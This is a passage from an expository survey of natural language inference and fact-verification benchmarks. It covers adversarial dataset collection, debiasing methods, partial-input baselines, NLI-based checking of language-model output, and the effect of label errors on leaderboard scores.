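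VitaminC mostly tests small factual changes. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) estimates that about 47% of VitaminC's real edits change a number. The paper uses 5,227 cases from VitaminC's test set in which a changed number alone changes a claim's label. A model could do well on these cases and still miss an edit from "causes" to "may cause".

### Claims written to fool a model

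Researchers can also have people search for a model's weaknesses. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build ANLI, a natural language inference dataset. A paid worker read a short passage and tried to write a hypothesis that fit a given label but that a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label.

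After each round, Nie and colleagues trained stronger models on the new examples and had workers try to fool those. The last two columns of the table show how well RoBERTa did on each round's test set after training on all three rounds and several older datasets, first with both texts and then with only the hypothesis:

| Round | Model to fool | Average tries | Confirmed errors | Both texts | Hypothesis only |
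|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 18.3% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 6.4 | 8.1% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 6.4 | 8.6% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The models became harder to fool, and the people who checked the labels confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. The test sets are hard by design because all 3,200 of their examples are confirmed errors.

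Hypotheses written adversarially still contained clues to the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing, so the clues it had learned from those datasets didn't help. But the hypothesis-only model in the table, which was also trained on ANLI, scored 43% to 50%, so ANLI's writers had evidently left new clues. In the last two rounds, giving RoBERTa the passage as well improved its accuracy by less than three points.

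Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test rather than to poor training data, since RoBERTa reached about 86% on MultiNLI after training on ANLI alone. A low score on ANLI is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the passage or misunderstood it.

A competition applied a similar idea to fact verification, with teams that built systems, teams that tried to break them and teams that repaired them. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) report the results in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. Each breaking team submitted up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers of each label. The organisers checked what share of a team's claims were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines. They used this share as a weight when they calculated a system's resilience:

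resilience = Σ *cₐ* × *fₐ* / Σ *cₐ*

Here *cₐ* is the share of valid claims from team *a*, and *fₐ* is the system's FEVER score on that team's claims. A mistake therefore lowers a system's overall score more if the claims came from a team with a higher share of valid claims.

All eight systems did much worse than on the original test. The 2018 winner fell from 64.2% to 30.5%, less than the roughly 33% it could have scored by always answering NEI. The most resilient system, Papelo's, reached 37.3%, although its original score was one of the lowest. Only one team entered the repair stage, and it raised its system's resilience from 32.9% to 36.6%.

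One successful trick was to replace a date with a small calculation, such as "4 years before 2005" for "in 2001". Another was to paraphrase Wikipedia with words from unrelated texts. On nine claims of this type, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time on average, but none returned the right evidence along with the right label, so they all scored zero. The competition therefore tested how well systems found evidence as much as how well they used it.

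VitaminC's training data also helped on these harder claims. With the evidence supplied, adding it to FEVER improved a larger ALBERT model from 72.6% to 80.9% on FEVER 2.0's supported and refuted claims. On ANLI, the same model improved only from 36.0% to 40.3%.

### Reweighting the training claims

Writing new data is expensive, so researchers have also tried to get less biased models from the data they already have. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER by giving some training claims more weight. If claim *i* has an extra weight *αᵢ*, the model's error on it counts 1 + *αᵢ* times. A program chooses the weights before training starts. It measures the bias of a phrase *w* towards a label *l* as:

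bias(*w*, *l*) = total weight of the claims with *w* and *l* / total weight of the claims with *w*

The program then looks for weights that make each phrase's largest bias as small as possible, with a penalty for large weights. For claims containing "did not", the weights lowered the refuted share from 83% to 35%. If 83 of 100 such claims were refuted and each kept a weight of 1, the other 17 would need an average weight of about 9 to reach 35%. Any wrong labels among those 17 would also be counted about nine times on average.

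### Multiplying two models' probabilities

A product of experts makes a similar adjustment during training. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) describe the method in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. They train a main model, which reads the claim and the evidence, together with a claim-only model. If these give label *l* the probabilities *m*(*l*) and *c*(*l*), the combined probability is:

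*p*(*l*) = *m*(*l*) × *c*(*l*) / Σₖ *m*(*k*) × *c*(*k*)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels, so the combined probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make *p* high for the correct label. If the claim-only model already makes *p* high, training changes the main model very little. The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − *p*(correct), instead of the 1 − *m*(correct) of ordinary training. After training, the researchers discard the claim-only model.

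Suppose a claim contains "did not", and the claim-only model gives 90% to "refuted" and 5% to each of the other labels. The main model is still unsure and gives 50% to the correct label and 25% to each of the others. The effect depends on which label is correct:

| Correct label | Combined probability of that label | Push, ordinary training | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 0.45 / 0.475 = 95% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
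| Supported | 0.025 / 0.2625 = 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The refuted claim has about a tenth of its usual influence on training because its label can be predicted from its wording. The supported claim has almost twice its usual influence because it is an exception to the pattern. If the wording contained no clue, the claim-only model would give each label a probability of one third, and the main model would learn as it does in ordinary training.

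Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried multiplying each example's error by (1 − *c*(correct))². In the example, the refuted claim would keep 1% of its influence and the supported one 90%.

A partner model that sees only the claim can correct only for clues in the claim. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word matching, BERT scored 61.9% after ordinary training and 60.4% after training with a hypothesis-only partner. It scored 66.3% when the partner instead measured how many words the two texts shared. Researchers using this method therefore have to know which shortcut to look for.

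Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this requirement in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*. Their second model reads both texts but has only 4 million parameters, while the main model has 110 million. They expected such a small model to learn mostly shortcuts. They examined 1,000 MultiNLI training pairs that it had confidently mislabelled, and 86% fit one of two known patterns. The model had either taken a negation in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction or taken many shared words as a sign of entailment.

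### Gains, costs and luck

These methods all improved BERT's accuracy on symmetric FEVER, usually at some cost on the original development set:

| Method | Symmetric FEVER, before and after | Original FEVER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Schuster and colleagues) | 58.3% → 61.6% | 86.2% → 84.6% |
| Product with a claim-only model (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 56.5% → 66.3% | 86.0% → 86.5% |
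| Product with a small model (Sanh and colleagues) | 55.1% → 60.0% | 85.6% → 82.0% |
| The same, combined with ordinary training (Sanh and colleagues) | 55.1% → 57.9% | 85.6% → 85.3% |

Some loss of accuracy on FEVER's development set is to be expected, since the clues are as useful there as in the training data. The second row seems to show no loss, but Sanh and colleagues give its final figure as 84.5%, so one of the two papers probably contains an error.

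On SNLI, training with a product of experts lowered overall accuracy more for InferSent, an older and weaker network, than for BERT. InferSent's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.7% on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, but fell from 84.2% to 80.4% on the full test set. BERT gained 1.6 points on the hard pairs and lost 0.4 overall.

Results also vary with the random values that training starts from. Sanh and colleagues trained each model six times. Accuracy on symmetric FEVER had a standard deviation of 3.3 points for their product of experts and 1.5 for ordinary training. The average gain of 4.8 points is probably real, but someone who trained each model once would often see a gain as small as 1 point or as large as 8. Neither of the other two papers reports a spread for its FEVER results.

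An average can also hide a tradeoff between two kinds of error. Sanh and colleagues' method raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs that aren't entailments from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on the pairs that are from 98.1% to 81.1%. The model answered "entailment" less often overall, including when that was correct.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) reports that accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%. The share of test pairs on which the model agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

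There are several reasons to treat this result with caution. Mathew doesn't report how much the results vary between runs, and the comparison of different settings is a simulation. The paper also gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher one can't be right for this comparison, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs, so they couldn't agree on only 45%. The lower one is far below the 67% that a simple classifier reached in 2018, which suggests that Mathew's hypothesis-only model missed many of SNLI's clues.

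The method divides each example's weight by a power of the hypothesis-only model's confidence, whether or not that model is right, so it isn't a true product of experts either. An entailment that contains "Nobody" therefore loses as much influence as a contradiction that contains it, although a model most needs to learn from exceptions like these entailments.

### What partial-input tests leave open

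All this work started from baselines that see only part of the input, and their scores, high or low, are easy to misread. A high score doesn't show that a model given the full input ignores the part the baseline can't see, as Srikanth and Rudinger found when they rewrote SNLI premises. They compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples with clues that give away the answer. The person could cheat, but might still learn to do the task properly when given all the information.

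Srikanth and Rudinger also made 300 changes to examples of defeasible inference. In one example, the additional sentence "Blackout curtains cover the windows" makes it less likely that a concert is at night. When the hypothesis is changed to say that the concert is during the day, the same sentence makes it more likely. RoBERTa gave the new label in about three quarters of such cases, even though the additional sentence was unchanged and had often been enough to predict the old label. They therefore call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

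A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of artefacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with a version of SNLI that they spoiled on purpose. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the combination gave away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
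|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. A model that sees both code words can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

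Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and corrected 15% of the pairs the model had got wrong. The word "camera" helped it label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, presumably because people in captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider such a word useless to a human reader. It is arguably weak evidence against crying, but it doesn't establish a contradiction.

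Symmetric FEVER has the same limitation. It removes clues to the label that appear in the claim alone or the evidence alone, but not those in the relation between them. In one set of four claim-evidence pairs, one claim calls Tim Roth an English actor and the other an American actor, and the two pieces of evidence differ only in the same word. A program that checks whether the nationalities match would label all four pairs correctly. It would fail on the pairs about Magic Johnson, where "Lakers" appears in both claims.

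A more direct test is to change only the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. The researchers move a cue within the record of the agent's work and leave the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. The equivalent for a FEVER claim about a two-player final would be to replace "did not win" with "lost" and keep the evidence the same. A model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict both times.

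## Using these labels to check what language models write

Language models often add things to a summary that the source doesn't contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when they summarised documents. A verifier can look for such additions using natural language inference, with the source as the premise and the generated sentence as the hypothesis. An inference model outputs the probability that the source entails the sentence, and the sentence passes if that probability is above a threshold, often 0.5.

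*TRUE* (2022) compared this method with others on eleven datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. It measured each method by AUC, the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen supported text higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 50%. An inference model trained on ANLI had the highest average AUC of any single method, though two others came within a point. It scored 93.2% on FEVER with the evidence supplied, and averaged 81.5% on the nine datasets other than FEVER and VitaminC.

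AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working verifier needs one. Where a dataset had separate development data, the researchers chose the threshold that maximised

√(share of unsupported texts caught × share of supported texts kept)

A verifier that flags every sentence catches all the unsupported ones but keeps none of the others, so it scores zero.

### Three labels become two

The datasets in *TRUE* used different labels, so the researchers converted them all to "consistent" and "inconsistent". For FEVER, the conversion merges two labels that call for different corrections:

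| FEVER's label | Label in *TRUE* | What an editor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Consistent | Keep the sentence |
| Refuted | Inconsistent | Correct it from the source |
| Not enough information (NEI) | Inconsistent | Look for another source, or cut it |

One source in the collection reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died aged 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. An editor can correct this from the source. If the summary had instead named her birthplace, an editor couldn't confirm or correct it from the source, and the sentence might well be true. A two-way verifier flags both sentences in the same way. The conversion to two labels thus restores the True/False scheme of the first RTE challenge.

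The researchers deliberately gave up the distinction because they wanted to judge a text only by its source, whether or not it was true. They also argued that people who filter generated text need a yes-or-no answer. Merging the labels also removes some disputes. FEVER and FEVEROUS classify the claim that Shakira is Canadian differently, but it is unsupported under both. Nobody has to decide whether a sentence describing Ron Weasley as a character in the Harry Potter series refutes "Ron Weasley is a President" or merely fails to support it.

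However, the merged class mixes different kinds of replies. BEGIN, one of the dialogue datasets, divides its neutral replies into invented facts, off-topic replies and generic ones, and all three count as inconsistent after the merge. The verifiers also flagged harmless personal remarks. In one reply, a chatbot correctly explained the word "philately" but added that it had never heard of stamps, which the source didn't confirm.

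A model with three outputs gives separate probabilities for contradiction and neutral, even if a checker applies a threshold only to entailment. It might give one sentence 5% for entailment and 90% for contradiction, and another 5% for entailment and 90% for neutral. The threshold treats both sentences alike, but a developer could also display the other two probabilities. This isn't possible with a model trained on labels that merge contradiction and neutral, because it gives one probability for both.

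### Splitting an answer into small claims

A long answer can contain many statements, of which only one is wrong. Many systems therefore split the answer into small claims and check each one separately. As in FEVEROUS, the whole is supported only if every part is, and a part is supported if at least one source document supports it. With *M*(*D*, *a*) equal to 1 if document *D* supports part *a* and 0 if it doesn't, the verdict is:

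verdict = min over parts *a* of [ max over documents *D* of *M*(*D*, *a*) ]

Taking the maximum works poorly when the evidence is spread across documents, as it is for the claim about Claire Danes and her English husband, because the system has to combine the two articles first.

The minimum makes the rule demanding. Suppose an answer has ten parts, each 95% likely to be right, and that errors in different parts are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

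0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

*MiniCheck* (2024) mentions biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 small facts. If each fact has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, 26% of biographies with 26 facts and 12% of those with 41 would be free of errors. Errors are seldom fully independent, because a model that confuses two people will probably get several facts wrong at once. At the same accuracy per fact, the chance that a ten-part answer is entirely right is between 50% and 95%, depending on how the errors are related.

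The same arithmetic applies to the verifier's mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts, independently of one another, and every part must pass, it will reject about 40% of fully supported ten-part answers. Some methods in *TRUE* average the scores of the parts instead. This avoids many false rejections but can miss a single wrong detail in otherwise accurate text.

Each part also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "This is not considered overpopulation" without knowing what "this" refers to. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to make claims stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. This made none of the eight verifiers more accurate, perhaps because they could usually infer what words like "this" referred to from the source.

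Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, split the premise rather than the hypothesis. This reverses the rule for entailment, so one fact that agrees with the hypothesis is enough, provided that the model also labels the whole pair as entailment. The same condition applies to contradiction, and every other pair is neutral, so the method still distinguishes false statements from unproved ones. For example, if the hypothesis is that a publisher acquired the *Ottawa Sun* in the late nineties, the method can point to the phrase in the premise that dates the purchase to 1988.

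### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck

The main benchmark for verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced with ten existing datasets. Language models wrote most of the claims, and people labelled each claim against a document. The benchmark's leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, says it measures whether evidence documents support a statement, so a statement can be true and still count as unsupported. An eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added after the paper appeared, and the test set now has 29,320 claims.

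The benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

On RAGTruth, a program that accepted every claim would score 92% on ordinary accuracy but 50% on this measure. The overall score is the unweighted average across datasets, so WiCE, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

*MiniCheck* also trained small verifiers. For the training data, one language model split a claim into parts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each part that implied it together but not separately. GPT-4 then turned these sentences into a document that supported the claim. Leaving out one sentence usually produced a second document that didn't support it, so the same claim appeared with both labels, as in VitaminC.

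The best of these verifiers had 770 million parameters and was trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from ANLI, with the contradiction and neutral labels merged. It scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The same base model scored only 61.4% when trained on ANLI alone, so inference data evidently weren't enough to teach it to check longer documents.

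Scores have risen slowly since then. The table compares the 2024 results with those of two of the best systems from November 2026. One is nimble-v4-max, a model built to answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The other is Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore, which splits claims into parts, asks up to three commercial models questions about them, and combines the answers by a fixed rule.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | GPT-4, 2024 | MiniCheck, 2024 | nimble-v4-max, 2026 | GauntletScore, 2026 |
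|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 66.7 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 80.4 | 72.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 59.2 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Average of the original ten datasets | 75.3 | 74.7 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Average of all eleven | | | 79.5 | 79.5 |

The best overall scores are more than four points higher than GPT-4's, but about one point of this gain comes from adding RAGTruth, on which recent systems do well. Scores on ExpertQA have barely improved.

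The benefit of splitting claims seems to depend on their length. For *MiniCheck*'s claims, which typically had two to four parts, splitting raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 points but doubled the cost, and it lowered the best small verifier's average by 1.4 points. On AggreFact-CNN, where summaries are several sentences long, GauntletScore beat one of its own component models by nine points. Hobbs and Hinson attribute about half of the extra correct verdicts they examined to reading the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE, GauntletScore did four points worse than the same component, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial missing detail. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they had AI agents examine the errors.

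### Recent scores on the older datasets

There seem to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026 on SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI. The most thorough test is from 2024, when Madaan and colleagues gave several inference datasets to six base models, which are language models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The models did poorly on the main inference datasets without worked examples and much better with a few. These are the most informative recent scores, including some from earlier sections:

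| Dataset and test | Accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 93.1% | Best listed system, 2021 |
| SNLI, 225 relabelled neutral pairs | 91.4% | Small open model, 2026 |
| MultiNLI | About 80–90% | Best base models, 2024 |
| ANLI, third round | At most 70% | Best base models, 2024 |
| FEVER, two labels, with a summary of Wikipedia text | 89.3% | GPT-4o, 2026 |
| FEVER, three labels, with its own search | 62–66% | Small language model, 2026 |
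| FEVEROUS, two labels, with the annotators' evidence | 76–82% | Five language models, 2026 |

We can probably infer little about current models from the ANLI figure, because current models are far more capable than those of 2024. The 91.4% from *In the Eye of the Beholder* is less impressive than it looks. Most of the pairs in that paper kept their neutral label after new annotators judged them, so a program that always answered "neutral" would probably score more than 80%.

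The *fact checking* page on Wizwand, a website that collects published scores, lists a macro F1 of 74.72 as the best result on the FEVEROUS test set. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. This result can't be compared with the 2021 baseline's score of 18%, because the baseline also had to return the right evidence.

### Wrong and disputed labels

A model can lose points because it misjudged the evidence or because the gold label is wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, got wrong, and found that all of them were open to interpretation. In one pair, the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's "the best". The gold label is neutral, but the model labelled the pair entailment, as did 66 of the 100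 people who annotated it for ChaosNLI.

Models also gain undeserved points from disputed labels. For the pair "Sorry but that's how it is" and "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it", the model was marked correct for choosing the gold label, contradiction, although more of the 100 annotators chose entailment than contradiction.

When Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels of the disputed MultiNLI pairs with the majority label from 100 annotators, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7%. On the disputed SNLI pairs, the average accuracy of all six models hardly changed. Better labels therefore remove only part of the error on these pairs, and even the largest model often disagreed with the majority.

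*MERGE* (2025) looked for pairs that every inference model it tested got wrong. These made up 0.7% of its SNLI pairs and less than 0.3% of its MultiNLI pairs, and annotators had disagreed widely on 66% of them. In one, the premise is that a man and a lady sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of "their latest novel". Three of the five annotators chose entailment, though nothing in the premise suggests that the book is their latest.

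Fact verification has similar problems. *TRUE* checked 80 texts that its three best methods had all misclassified and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 of 100 texts chosen at random. Wrong labels were over four times as common among the misclassified texts, but in most of these cases the label was right and the methods were wrong.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, carried out a larger check on 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models judge every claim and looked for cases where at least one disagreed with the gold label. Three further checks by language models removed answers with poor reasoning. Two of the researchers then read each of the remaining 344 cases:

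| Finding | Claims | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The gold label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

When a model's answer differed from the label and came with good reasons, the answer was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. In ExpertQA, at least 21 of the 100 sampled labels were wrong or ambiguous, which probably helps explain why scores on that dataset have stayed near 60%.

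Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original datasets. They had already discarded about 42% of the claims because those claims couldn't be verified on their own, and had balanced the labels. They also didn't read the claims on which all four models agreed with the gold label, so they would have missed any mistakes that the models shared with the annotators.

After the corrections, the newer, larger version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Part of this change follows from the method, because the researchers could correct a label only where a large language model had given a different one, which would tend to favour similar models. They excluded the four models used to select the cases from the ranking, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them.

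Errors are also common in related datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found mistakes in about 42.5% of the validation examples in FOLIO, which pairs everyday English with formal logic. Some were in the logical formulas rather than the labels, but models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected data. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that errors in the AVeriTeC dataset caused most of the wrong verdicts among 20 claims its team examined. The team was judging its own system, so it may have been more inclined to blame the data.

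### Solved, or too noisy to separate good judges

High scores could mean that models now judge evidence well enough for the task to count as solved. They could also mean that the labels no longer separate good judges of evidence from adequate ones. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that label errors make a benchmark unstable once models approach the error rate of the labels themselves. A simple model shows how far this could explain the results. If a judge is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of two-way labels is wrong at random, the judge's measured accuracy is:

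measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of the labels wrong, as in the random sample from *TRUE*, a perfect judge scores 90%, one that is right 99% of the time scores 89.2%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86.0%. The 4-point gap between the last two shrinks only to 3.2 points, so random errors wouldn't hide a large difference. But a score much above 90% would be suspicious, since the model would have to reproduce the annotators' mistakes to get it.

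The SNLI and MultiNLI labels seem to have reached the limit of what they can measure in strong models. So many of the remaining errors involve disputed labels that another point of accuracy might only mean closer agreement with a few annotators' votes. Inference is still not a solved problem, because a model can also gain accuracy from artefacts in the hypotheses, and one that does well on photo captions may still judge a long report poorly.

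LLM-AggreFact isn't solved either, but its labels can no longer rank the leading systems. The top five published systems are within one point of each other, while the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them changes that dataset's score by 0.9 points and the overall average by 0.08, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a statistical study that found many widely used benchmarks can no longer distinguish leading models.

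The labels still distinguish strong models from weak ones. On Seo and colleagues' corrected claims, macro F1 without worked examples ranged from 67.2 for a small Llama model to 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores also differed on CoverBench, a collection of claims that require combining several facts. MiniCheck scored 59.3 there, and o1 scored 75.1 with nine worked examples. A harder test with carefully checked labels could probably also separate today's best models.

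Models with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that leading models with comparable accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks gave different answers for between 16% and 38% of the questions. When Yang and Wang repeated published studies in education and political science with a different model labelling the data, some estimated effects changed by more than 80%, and a few changed direction.

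Two of the models inside GauntletScore had similar balanced accuracies on a sample of 2,992 claims, 78.7% and 79.6%, but the first was more lenient. It accepted 89.5% of supported claims and flagged 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the second accepted 79.7% and flagged 79.5%. At these rates, in a report with 1,000 sentences, 100 of them unsupported, the first model would miss about 32 unsupported sentences and wrongly flag about 95 supported ones. The second would miss about 20 and wrongly flag about 183.
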